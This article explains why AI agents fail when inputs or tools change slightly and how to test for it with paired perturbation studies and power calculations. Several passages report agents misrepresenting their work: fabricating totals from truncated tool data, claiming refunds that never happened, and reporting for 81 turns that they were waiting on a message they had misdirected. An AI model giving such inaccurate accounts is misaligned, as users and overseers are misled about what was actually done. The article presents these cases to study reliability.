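# Reliability of AI agents in production: how small changes in inputs and environments cause failures

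## What an agent depends on and how a small change breaks it

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop and reading what they return. A tool can be any software that the model operates by writing a structured request, such as a database, a payment system or a command line. Companies use agents to repair code, answer customers and run office work that takes many steps. The model chooses each action based on the text it has been given. Most of that text comes from people and programs, and nothing requires them to keep it stable. Customers word the same question differently, colleagues move files, and suppliers update services. Any of these changes can make an agent fail at a task it has completed before.

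An agent's robustness is the share of its success rate that it keeps when its inputs or environment change slightly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats robustness as one of four dimensions of reliability. Deliberate attacks, in which someone plants text to mislead the agent, are a separate subject.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose an online shop's agent receives a message from a customer who says a kettle bought three weeks ago has stopped working and asks for a refund. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes a general loop in which an agent takes in an observation, retrieves relevant information from its memory, proposes an action, passes the proposal through checks, executes it and updates its memory. The agent goes through this loop several times to handle the customer's request.

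1. The agent reads the customer's message together with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the shop wrote and the customer never sees. This step depends on the wording of both, and on any notes carried over from earlier conversations.
2. It looks up the order. The model knows the lookup tool only through its tool contract: the tool's name, its description, the arguments it accepts and the form of its results. The tool returns a record with an order number, a delivery date and a price.
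3. It opens the refund policy. For that it needs a path that still leads to the file, and a file that still holds the current rules.
4. It compares the delivery date with the 30 days that the policy allows, then calls the refund tool with the order number and the amount. If the payment system has no interface for programs, the agent clicks through web pages instead and depends on the labels and layout of the screen.
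5. It reads the confirmation and writes back to the customer.

Every step also depends on the scaffold and the version of the model. The scaffold is the software around the model that assembles its prompts, runs its tool calls and sets its limits. When a conversation outgrows the space available, the oldest part may drop out. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) points out that nothing signals the loss, because the missing text does not exist for the model. A new model version, or a new setting for the old one, can also disrupt behaviour that had been stable. Changes like these that build up after an agent has gone into use are usually called drift.

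### Three kinds of change

What a failure means depends on what the change did to the task.

A meaning-preserving change alters an agent's input or environment but not the task or its correct outcome. Examples from Rabanser and colleagues include a database that returns its columns in a different order, a different date format, and a customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". If an agent's success rate falls after such a change by more than it normally varies between runs, the defect is in the agent, because the task did not get harder.

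Other changes remove or falsify information. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests agents by making information missing, redundant or incorrect in four things an agent reads: the user's words, the procedures and policies, the context carried over from earlier, and the tool contracts. Redundant information doesn't change the correct outcome, so it is closer to the meaning-preserving changes. Missing information changes what counts as good behaviour. For example, one company valuation task leaves out a figure that the calculation needs. The right answer stays the same, but the agent can reach it only by asking for the figure, and an agent that guesses fails even if the guess looks reasonable.

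Blame is harder to assign when an agent is given incorrect information. Xu and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that reads an outdated policy and approves a refund that the current rules prohibit. The agent followed its instructions, so whether it is to blame depends on whether it had access to anything that contradicted the old file, such as a newer version in the same folder. If it didn't, a better model would not have helped, and whoever maintains the policy needs to fix the problem.

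The remaining kind is an outright fault, such as a timeout, a locked database or a server that returns an error. Here the agent should try again, find another route or report that it could not finish. *Claw-Eval*, a 2026 test suite for agents, separates transport faults, such as server errors and delays, from semantic faults, such as a stale article or two fields that contradict each other. A retry can clear a transport fault, but it returns the same stale article every time, so the agent has to notice that problem by reading. Retries are also risky when the action changes something in the world. If the refund tool paid the customer before its reply got lost, a second call pays twice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which a naive retry after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials.

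The same edit can fall under any of these headings. Suppose the shop's engineers rename the argument `order_id` to `order_ref`. The change preserves the meaning if they also update the tool contract, but makes the contract false if they forget. The service may then reject the old name with an error, or ignore the unknown argument and return something anyway. To interpret the result, a tester therefore needs to record whether the engineers updated the contract and how the service handled the old name, as well as the rename itself.

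### From the change to the failure

The most direct way a small change can break an agent is through tool names, because a model can't see what a tool does, only the words that describe it. Suppose the shop renames its refund tool `post_adjustment` and adds another called `issue_store_credit`. Both tools work, but neither name contains the word "refund", so a model that relied on that word to match the customer's request to the tool may now issue store credit instead. A false description is worse than an awkward one because, as Xu and colleagues observe, the tool can still be called and raises no execution error, so the agent gets no sign that its understanding of the tool is wrong.

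An agent can also fail because it never rechecks an assumption that was true, or looked true, at an early step. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) lists typical assumptions, such as who owns a file, which directory the agent is working in, and how much of the job is done. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Each later step was reasonable given the assumption that Alex had received the message.

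Agents often keep such assumptions despite having evidence against them. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, information contradicting the error appeared before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model did the annotation and the team has no figures for human agreement, but the runs show that agents did not always use the right information when they had it.

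Wrong values from a tool can also end up in an agent's answer. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, injected faults into tools that worked on real files and databases. In one run, a truncated read returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. They call this silent ingestion, meaning that the agent accepts the damaged data on first contact and bases its answer on it. Across four models, agents fabricated an answer in 38.3% of runs where a fault returned partial data. When the operating system refused access to a file, 15.3% of runs ended in fabrication and 78.1% in an honest report of failure or no answer. Even DeepSeek-V4, which fabricated least overall, did so in 27.2% of its partial-data runs.

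### Visible and silent failures

Conventional software usually fails with an error when a field is renamed. Suppose a hand-written refund program fetches `delivery_date` from the order record. If the field becomes `delivered_on`, the program stops at that line, and an engineer can fix it the same afternoon. An agent will often read `delivered_on` correctly and carry on, which is an advantage. But if the record also contains `dispatch_date`, the agent may use that instead, count the 30 days from the wrong day, and refuse a valid claim without raising an error.

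A silent failure is a wrong result that raises no error message. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools, lists three conditions: the call appears to succeed, the returned information falls short of what the task needs, and nothing adequately discloses the shortfall. A minor limitation in a database, such as returning only a page of partial results, can become a serious error when an agent reports those results as the complete evidence.

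Services that fail this way are common. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent requests with plausible mistakes to 15 public research APIs (interfaces through which programs request data). Eleven answered at least one of these requests with a success code and a wrong or incomplete result. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for the whole collection, up to 691 times too large; the others rejected unknown names with an error. A hand-written script with the same mistake would get the same wrong count, but a programmer writes the filter name once and can check it, while an agent writes a new request on every run.

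Agents notice faults that produce an error message more often than faults that return a plausible wrong value. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected single faults into multi-step tasks and recorded whether the agent treated the result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.2% of trials when a renamed parameter produced an error message, about the same as for a timeout, but in only 58.8% when a value had the right type and the wrong content. Agents also raised a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so the true rate of noticing bad values is lower than 58.8%. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), agents reused a plausible wrong value in a later tool call in 42.2% of cases, but never reused the text of an explicit error.

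Kraishan's six models were well behind the current frontier, but newer models still have the weakness. Dip and colleagues gave three GPT-5.6 models counting tasks on a service that silently returned wrong totals. With no safeguard, 70.2% of the answers were wrong. The test was hard because the service returned only a number, so the agent could detect the error only by sending more queries.

Ordinary monitoring does little better. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) records silent failures in a personal-assistant system with some 40 scheduled jobs and 4,286 unit tests. A person looking at the output caught about 70% of them, while the tests and health checks kept passing during most of the incidents. This is one system with one maintainer, but the reason is general, since an error-rate dashboard cannot detect failures that produce no errors.

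### How errors accumulate

A small drop in an agent's accuracy at each step compounds into a large drop over a whole task. If a task needs $N$ steps and the agent gets each one right with probability $p$, it gets all of them right with probability $p^N$. For a 20-step task, an agent that is 99% accurate per step has about an 82% chance of getting every step right ($0.99^{20}$). At 98% per step, the chance falls to about 67%.

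| Success per step | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| 99% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 98% | 67% | 36% | 13% |
| 95% | 36% | 8% | 1% |

A change can do this much harm by affecting only one step. If a renamed tool lowers the success rate of one step in the 20-step agent from 99% to 80%, overall success drops from 82% to 66%, about as far as if every step had dropped to 98%.

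The formula assumes that an error at one step doesn't affect the next and that no error is ever repaired. Repair makes a large difference. If the agent errs on 2% of its steps but catches and fully repairs half of those errors, its effective success rate is 99% per step, and its success over 20 steps returns to 82%. Wang and colleagues use a fuller model with illustrative parameters. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up a hidden error, and a run with a hidden error has a 5% chance of collapsing. Without recovery, about a tenth of runs have avoided collapse after 100 steps. If runs with a hidden error also have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, the share rises to about six tenths.

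Errors at different steps are not independent either. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs, most with a label on every step, in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. Hard tasks probably account for some of that gap, since they produce clusters of errors even when one error doesn't cause the next.

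Researchers disagree about whether long runs go better or worse than a constant error rate predicts. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of agent failures, argues that fewer long runs stay free of errors than predicted, because agents rarely detect and undo an early mistake. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *APIFlow-Bench*. Based on the success rates for single subtasks, 41.4% of 20-subtask chains would succeed if subtasks succeeded or failed independently, but 74.4% did. Part of the difference comes from the grading, which skips earlier subtasks that nothing later depends on. The rest may arise because a model that handles the start of a task tends to handle the remainder.

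The measurement is more convincing than the argument, since being unable to undo mistakes cannot by itself make the first mistake more likely. Clustering also explains how both observations can arise. If the two rates from Rahman and colleagues held throughout, about 4.8% of all steps would be wrong. If those errors were spread evenly, 37% of 20-step runs would have none. With the clustering, 54% would have none, and the other runs would have more errors each. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, is compatible with this. It calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law" and describes outcomes that split between fine and badly derailed.

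Whether an agent recovers from a mistake depends heavily on the feedback its environment gives. Rahman and colleagues found that agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs after a first mistake. In software engineering the figure was 72%, because a failing test or an error trace exposed what the agent had missed. In computer use it was 19%. Agents noticed the mistake more often there, but had no comparable way to check whether their repair had worked.

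## Testing an agent by changing one thing at a time

A paired test shows whether a particular change breaks an agent. The tester runs the same agent on the same tasks with and without a deliberate change, called a perturbation, and compares the results task by task. If everything else stays fixed, any difference in success comes from the change or from chance, and much of the effort goes into ruling out chance.

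### The procedure

The tester starts by choosing real tasks whose outcome a program can check. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls each attempt at a task a trial and the logic that scores it a grader. For the refund agent, a good grader would check that the payment records contain exactly one refund after the run, for the right order and the right amount. It would ignore the agent's closing message, which may report a refund that never went through. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) graded a flight booking in the same way, by checking that the reservation was confirmed and had the right passenger's name. Grading only the end state matters in a paired test because an agent may take different but equally good steps when its input changes.

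Graders make mistakes too. Anthropic reports that a grader marked Claude Opus 4.5 as failing a flight-booking problem after the model found a loophole in the policy that gave the user a better result. Someone should read a sample of the failed runs before trusting the scores. The tasks should also be ones that the agent usually completes before anything is changed, since a task it always fails can't show whether a change made it perform worse.

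Next the tester makes one change, such as rewording a message or renaming an argument. For code, a program can generate many such variants at random. If two things change at once and the agent fails, the result doesn't show which one caused the failure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) lists what has to stay the same between the two versions: the model version, its decoding settings, the prompts, the task data, the tool definitions and permissions, the scaffold and the grader. A review of one of Jarmak's own designs found that two versions of a task shared a label, but one used a transformed copy of the code repository and the other used the original, so Jarmak treated the comparison as invalid. The provider of a hosted model may also update it without notice. Running the two versions alternately, instead of one this week and the other next week, keeps such an update from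 affecting only one of them.

The tester then has to confirm that the change is fair, meaning that the goal survives and a solution still exists. Xu and colleagues gave this job in AgentPerturb to a language model that had no part in writing the change. It applied four checks:

- Only the intended part of the task differs from the original.
- The agent still has to reach the same outcome. An edit that makes a different answer correct fails this check.
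- At least one way of reaching that outcome remains.
- The changed task still runs.

If a change failed any of these checks, the team rejected it and generated another. The company valuation task mentioned earlier shows how a change can remove information and still be fair. The task asks how much value an acquisition adds. The buyer's business trades at 17.1 times its earnings, the buyer pays 4.5 times earnings for the target, and the target earns $466 million, so the answer is (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or about $5,872 million. The changed version deletes the 17.1 from the notes carried over from an earlier conversation, but the figure still appears twice in a slide deck that the agent can open, and a simulated user will provide it if asked. In one failed run, the agent neither checked the deck nor asked the user. It multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported $2,097 million, which is the price of the acquisition,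 not the value it adds. The failure counts against the agent because it could still have got the missing figure from either source.

A language model can approve an unfair change, so it is worth having a person or a script solve a sample of the changed tasks.

The tester now runs both versions of every task several times, each time from a fresh copy of the environment. Otherwise the refund from one run would still be in the records when the next one starts. (When the change arrives halfway through a task, both versions can continue from a saved state instead.)

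Finally, the tester compares the versions task by task. For each task $i$, let $d_i$ be the success rate with the change minus the success rate without it. The estimated effect is the average of these differences over all $n$ tasks, and its standard error is $s_d/\sqrt{n}$, where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. Treating the two overall averages as if they came from unrelated tasks would give the same estimate with more uncertainty, because it would include variation in task difficulty that the subtraction removes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for the reduction in variance. If the two sets of scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing them halves the variance of the difference without requiring more runs.

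### Why one failed run proves nothing

Suppose an agent completes a task 80% of the time, and a tester runs it once without a change and once with a change that has no effect. There is a 16% chance that the first run succeeds and the second fails (0.8 × 0.2). Across 50 such tasks, about eight would appear to break and about eight others would appear to improve, but a tester who looks only at new failures would miss the improvements.

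McNemar's test, which Jarmak recommends for pass-or-fail results, compares those two counts. If 11 of the 50 tasks broke and 5 improved, the success rate fell by 12 points, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 21% of the time.

Jarmak describes a comparison of two agent configurations on five tasks in which one led by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly because of a 0.300 advantage on a single task. After three runs per configuration, the overall lead fell to 0.0035 and the advantage on that task fell to exactly zero, because it had come from one unusually low score.

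Setting a language model's temperature to zero does not guarantee that the same request will produce the same text. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and temperature controls how randomly it picks among the likely candidates. At temperature zero it always picks the candidate with the highest score, but the scores vary slightly between runs, so the pick can change.

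Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the variation to rounding and server load. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost when added to so large a number, whereas 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and its software adds numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch. A customer's request can therefore receive slightly different scores at a busy hour than at a quiet one. The variation mostly doesn't come from parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order, as is commonly thought, since a graphics processor returns identical results when it repeats the same multiplication a thousand times.

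The differences are usually in the last digits and don't affect the output. But when two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, the differences can reverse their ranking, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also describes. Software that always adds in the same order would remove this source of variation, though it would run more slowly, and the user of a hosted model can't install it.

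A single changed token can change the outcome of an agent's task, while in a chatbot it may only change the phrasing. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, compared pairs of runs on software repair tasks. In one pair at temperature zero, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one run continued with a plan to "search for" a piece of code and the other with a plan to "check" the source. The first run then looked in a single file, put its patch in the wrong place and failed. The second looked in a whole directory and succeeded.

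Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs, with ten full passes through a 500-task benchmark for each of twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature. Nothing changed between passes of the same combination, but the best pass scored 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points higher than the worst. Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores steadier. Newer models have since overtaken the three open-weight models they tested, so the exact spread may not carry over. The problem persists with newer open-weight models. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared coding agents on such models and found that the weaker of two combinations scored higher in 28% to 44% of possible draws of three runs each.

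Token choice is only one source of variation. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) classifies the others by where they enter the agent, using a refund dispute as its running example. The table applies this classification to the shop's agent.

| Where variation enters | What might differ between two runs | What a tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tokens | The agent asks a question in one run and opens the order in the other | Repeat the runs |
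| Model server | Two nearly tied tokens swap places under a different load | Fix the model version and repeat the runs |
| Assembly of the prompt | A search returns a different passage of the refund policy | Save the retrieved text and reuse it |
| Scaffold | A timeout triggers a retry in one run only | Fix the scaffold's version and log every retry |
| Tools and data | The order's status changes between runs | Restore a snapshot or replay recorded responses |

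Lowering the temperature to get steadier results changes the agent under test, so it is a mistake unless the agent will also run at that temperature in production. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one model solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Miller points out that a lower temperature can also make a task that succeeds 60% of the time always succeed, and one that succeeds 40% of the time always fail. Results then vary less between runs but more between tasks, and repeating the runs can't reduce the variation between tasks.

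### How many tasks and runs a test needs

The size of the test depends on the smallest drop that would change a decision, which the tester should fix before seeing any results. Suppose there are $n$ tasks and $K$ runs of each version. In Miller's notation, adapted to a change instead of a second model, the standard error of the measured difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{K}\right)}$$

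Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the run-to-run variances on a typical task, without and with the change, and $\omega^2$ measures how much the true effect of the change differs from task to task.

In a hypothetical test, a team has 50 tasks and runs each version of each task 5 times. Every task has a success rate near 80%, and the change affects all of them equally, so $\omega^2$ is zero. Each pass-or-fail result has a variance of about 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The standard error is therefore $\sqrt{(0.32/5)/50}$, or about 3.6 points, and the 95% interval is the measured difference plus or minus 7 points.

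A measured drop of 6 points would lie inside that margin, so the team could not rule out that the change did nothing. If the true drop is 6 points, a test of this size will detect it only about 39% of the time. Testers usually aim for 80%, a figure known as the power of the test. To reach it, the formula requires

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left(\omega^2 + (\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2)/K\right)}{\delta^2}$$

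where $\delta$ is the drop to detect, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% rate of false alarms and 0.84 to 80% power. With the numbers above, the requirements are:

| True drop | Tasks needed at 5 runs per version | Or runs per version on 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | about 50 | 5 |
| 6 points | about 140 | 14 |
| 3 points | about 560 | 56 |

Detecting a drop half as large takes four times as much testing. A team limited to the original 50 tasks and 5 runs can look only for drops of 10 points or more, and should state that limit when it reports finding no drop.

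Detecting the 6-point drop takes 700 runs per version, either as 140 tasks at 5 runs each or as 50 tasks at 14 runs each. These two designs are equally good only because the example assumes that the change lowers success by the same amount on every task. Real changes often break a few tasks badly and don't affect the rest. If a change lowers success on one task in ten from 80% to 20% and does nothing to the others, the average drop is still 6 points, but the test needs about 210 tasks at 5 runs each to reach 80% power. With only 50 tasks, no number of repeats is enough, because the result depends too much on how many vulnerable tasks happen to be among the 50. More tasks are usually better than more repeats because repeats reduce only the run-to-run part of the error, while more tasks reduce all of it.

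The exception is a team that cares only about these 50 tasks, for example because the agent does no others. Differences between tasks then add no uncertainty, so repeated runs of the same tasks are enough.

Some repeats are still necessary because they show how consistent the agent is on each task and can expose failures concentrated in a few tasks, which the average hides. If a change does not affect a task, the chance of going from 5 successes out of 5 to none out of 5 is at most 1 in 1,024, so luck is an unlikely explanation for such a collapse. Three such collapses among 50 tasks also produce an average drop of 6 points, and they would justify a closer look even though the interval around the average includes zero. Jarmak considers three independent runs per version a workable minimum.

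A small pilot can show whether to add more tasks or more runs of each task. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between tasks. Extra runs are more useful when it is low, because a high value means the agent gets much the same result each time it repeats a task.

Published comparisons often fall short of these numbers. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) examined methods that automatically improve an agent's scaffold. The median gain reported in nine papers was 3.4 points. Detecting a gap of that size with 80% power takes 5 independent runs per method on a spreadsheet benchmark and 23 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. These counts are higher than they would be for rerunning a fixed scaffold, because each run repeats the whole improvement process and produces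 a different scaffold.

### AgentPerturb: twelve kinds of change on ten models

AgentPerturb, which Xu and colleagues published in October 2026, applies the paired design to ten models from that year. It tests missing, redundant and incorrect information in each of the four inputs described earlier (user's words, procedures, context and tool contracts), for a total of twelve kinds of change. The team took 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and corporate law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which covers long workflows in realistic software. Each model attempted each task once in its original form and once with each kind of change, all in the same scaffold.

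On average the models lost 21.8% of their original score on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon. For example, a fall from 25.0 to 18.4 is a loss of 26.4%. APEX-Agents gives partial credit, while Toolathlon grades each task as pass or fail.

| Model | APEX-Agents: original → changed | Loss | Toolathlon: original → changed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 → 29.7 | 12.6% |
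| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 → 28.3 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 → 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 → 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 → 23.0 | 28.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 → 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 → 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 → 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 → 8.3 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 → 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 → 7.1 | 40.8% |
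| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 → 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 → 7.1 | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 → 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 → 18.7 | 22.1% |

Every model's score fell on both benchmarks, so there is little doubt that the effect is negative. A model's original score is a poor guide to the size of its loss. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest original score on APEX-Agents and lost the most. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both started at 64.0, but Hunyuan-3-High lost 15.5% and Qwen3.8-Max lost 43.1%.

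The figures for single models are imprecise because each original score comes from one run of 25 tasks. GLM-5.2's 16% on Toolathlon is 4 tasks out of 25. If it had completed 3, its loss would have been about 41% instead of 55.6%. Kimi-K3 lost very little on APEX-Agents, but its original score was 40, far below its predecessor's 68, so unlucky original runs may have made its loss look smaller than it is. DeepSeek-V4-Pro helped to construct the changes, which may have made them easier for it to handle.

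More capable models tended to lose less, but the link is weak. Xu and colleagues compared the losses with a general index of model capability and found no statistically significant relationship on either benchmark, although a sample of ten models could reveal only a strong one. The three highest-ranked models lost less than half as much as the others on average, but the two DeepSeek models are one point apart on the index and one lost ten times as much as the other on APEX-Agents. The ranking of models on one benchmark also barely predicted their ranking on the other, so someone choosing a model for a particular job would have to test robustness on that job.

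The most harmful kind of change also depended on the tasks. Results for each kind are available for five of the models. On APEX-Agents, changes to the written procedures did the most damage, though several other kinds did nearly as much. On Toolathlon, leaving information out of the user's request did far more damage than any other kind of change.

#### Changes to tool descriptions

For one model, Hunyuan-3-High, the team grouped 67 changes to the tool contracts by type of edit. The tools themselves worked as before.

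| Edit to the tool contract | Example | Edits tested | Drop in success (points) | Change in mean tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite a description | State falsely that a file reader accepts only certain file types | 19 | 21.1 | +97,616 |
| Remove an allowed value | Delete "list" from the actions of a calendar tool | 6 | 16.7 | −2,452 |
| Add a tool that does not exist | Advertise a tool for compressing folders | 23 | 4.3 | −19,691 |
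| Remove a tool | Hide the file reader | 19 | 5.3 | +11,652 |

Rewritten descriptions did the most damage, although they might look like the smallest edit to a person comparing the two contracts. This fits the earlier point that a false description raises no error, whereas calling a nonexistent tool returns one immediately.

The table is based on small counts. A drop of 21.1 points over 19 edits is a net loss of four tasks, and each of the other three rows is a net loss of one. The edits were also applied to different tasks. The result is a good reason to test descriptions, but it doesn't establish that they are four times as dangerous as missing tools.

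#### Costs and unnoticed errors

A success rate can also hide a rise in token use. When Hunyuan-3-High succeeded despite a change, it used 73% more tokens on average than in its original successes. The median hardly moved because most runs used about as many tokens as before. A few runs with very high token use, some of them caught in near-endless loops, accounted for the rise. In one episode, the carried-over notes named a search tool that was unavailable and the wrong tool for reading documents. The notes also included an instruction to check the real tool definitions, but the agent guessed at argument formats instead. It needed six steps to make a call that it had made at step two in the original task. A team that sets a token budget based on typical runs would underestimate how many tokens these cases use.

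Xu and colleagues also read 30 episodes in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had completed the original task but failed the changed one. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. In two, it briefly expressed doubt. In the remaining episode, it identified a problem but stopped work without asking the user or rechecking the source. The agent never suggested that someone had altered its instructions, context or tools. The most common first mistake, in 13 episodes, was to accept a wrong value and use it in the answer.

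This agrees with the evidence on silent failures, but it is weaker than it looks. The sample consists only of failures, so it can't show how often the model detected a problem and recovered. With one run per version, some of these failures would probably have happened without any change, and in those cases the change caused no problem for the model to detect. The audit also covers only a small part of the model's failures. Ten of the 30 episodes come from APEX-Agents, where the model's average score fell by 41 points over 300 runs.

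#### What the averages measure

The 21.8% and 26.4% averages estimate how agents cope with misleading or incomplete material across a fixed set of difficult cases, not the effect of simply rewording a request. Eight of the twelve kinds of change remove or falsify information. The other four, the redundant kinds, leave everything the agent needs in place but can add 300 words or more of irrelevant backstory. The changes are also harder than a random sample of everyday ones, because the instructions for writing them called for versions that would mislead a careless agent but not a careful one. The averages don't measure how often such cases arise in a particular company.

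The study has other limits that a larger budget could remove. It ran each episode once, used one scaffold, and tested each change alone, whereas several changes may coincide in production. It included only the 25 of 79 Toolathlon tasks that finished all their runs within the computing budget, which may have favoured shorter tasks. Most Toolathlon attempts also failed without any change, so they could not show whether a change would cause a failure.

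### Raising the stress in steps

Changing one thing at a time shows which change does harm, but not how much of that change an agent can tolerate. ReliabilityBench, which Gupta published in January 2026, increases the difficulty in steps. Light rewording uses synonyms, different date formats and a different order of requirements. Medium rewording adds irrelevant details, paraphrases and corrections partway through the request. Separately, the tools either work normally or fail on about one call in six, with faults such as timeouts, rate limits (a service temporarily refusing more requests) and partial responses. The tester runs every combination and can see whether rewording and faults together do more harm than either alone.

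The test covered 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gupta ran each combination twice with two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both long superseded. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, success fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% at the medium level. That is 14 more failures in 160 runs, but the runs repeat the same 20 tasks, so the uncertainty is larger than it would be with 160 different tasks. Smaller differences in the study are very weak evidence. For example, Gupta names rate limits as the most harmful fault because the success rate was 93.75% with them and 96.25% with a mixture of faults, a difference of two runs out of 80.

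The design is now more useful than the results. If success falls further each time the stress increases, the decline is less likely to be due to chance, and the tester learns roughly where performance becomes unacceptable. The drawback is that each level combines several changes, so when success drops at the medium level, the tester has to test the irrelevant details, the paraphrases and the corrections separately to find out which caused it.

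## Reworded questions and edited instructions

An agent takes instructions from three kinds of text, and people reword all of them. Users phrase their requests in different ways, developers edit the system prompt, and staff update the documents that explain how to do particular jobs. In many products, these documents are called skills, and each skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent loads when a task matches it.

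A rewording that keeps every fact should do less harm than the missing and false information in AgentPerturb, and it often does none. When it does harm, the agent usually leaves something out. It may not call a tool it needs, take an instruction too literally, or reply before finishing the job.

### The user's request

In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) reworded requests to email assistants in ten styles. One language model wrote the new versions and another checked that each still asked for exactly the same thing. The table shows how six of the styles changed the success rate of GPT-5.6-Terra, in percentage points. ToolTalk and WorkBench require the agent to act, while EnronQA only requires it to answer questions about stored emails. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

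| Style of the request | ToolTalk | WorkBench | EnronQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording (success rate) | 52.7% | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| Indirect | −22.4* | −10.7* | −3.2* |
| Formal | −13.9* | −12.2* | −1.0 |
| Casual | −4.0 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Wordy | −4.7 | −1.9 | −3.0* |
| Emotional | −8.7 | −8.5* | +0.5 |
| Ungrammatical | −9.3* | −4.1 | −1.8 |

The study made 42 such comparisons, counting the other styles and four varieties of English, and the asterisks aren't corrected for that number, so about two asterisks would appear by chance alone. The losses from indirect and formal requests are harder to dismiss as chance because they are large and occur on both agent benchmarks. The ToolTalk losses may be somewhat overstated, though, because a plain, concise rewrite meant as a control also lowered scores there by 9.0 points.

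With formal requests, the share of WorkBench tasks in which the agent called no tool rose from 0.4% to 12.2%, an increase about as large as the whole drop in performance. Unwanted changes to the mailbox and calendar data fell from 8.9% of tasks to 4.8%. With indirect requests, the agent nearly always called a tool, but its calls matched the correct ones less often. On ToolTalk, the share of required calls that the agent made fell by 10 to 11 percentage points with both styles, and incorrect actions did not rise significantly.

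A likely reason is that both styles make the verb that names the action less prominent. Suppose the customer with the broken kettle writes "I was wondering whether anything could be done about my kettle" instead of "Please refund my kettle". The agent may explain the refund policy correctly but never issue the refund. Chen and colleagues found that at most 12.5% of the indirect versions kept the original request's main verb as their main verb. The formal versions usually kept the verb but often moved it into a subordinate clause.

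Some of these failures are defensible. A shop might prefer an agent that asks before it pays out money on a hint, but the benchmarks count asking as a failure. A team testing its own agent should decide beforehand which actions need an explicit request, and score clarifying questions accordingly.

GPT-5.6-Terra had the highest success rate on ToolTalk with the original wording, but its success rate also fell the most when requests were indirect. GPT-5.4-mini's rate fell by 19.7 points and Kimi-K2.6's by 14.3.

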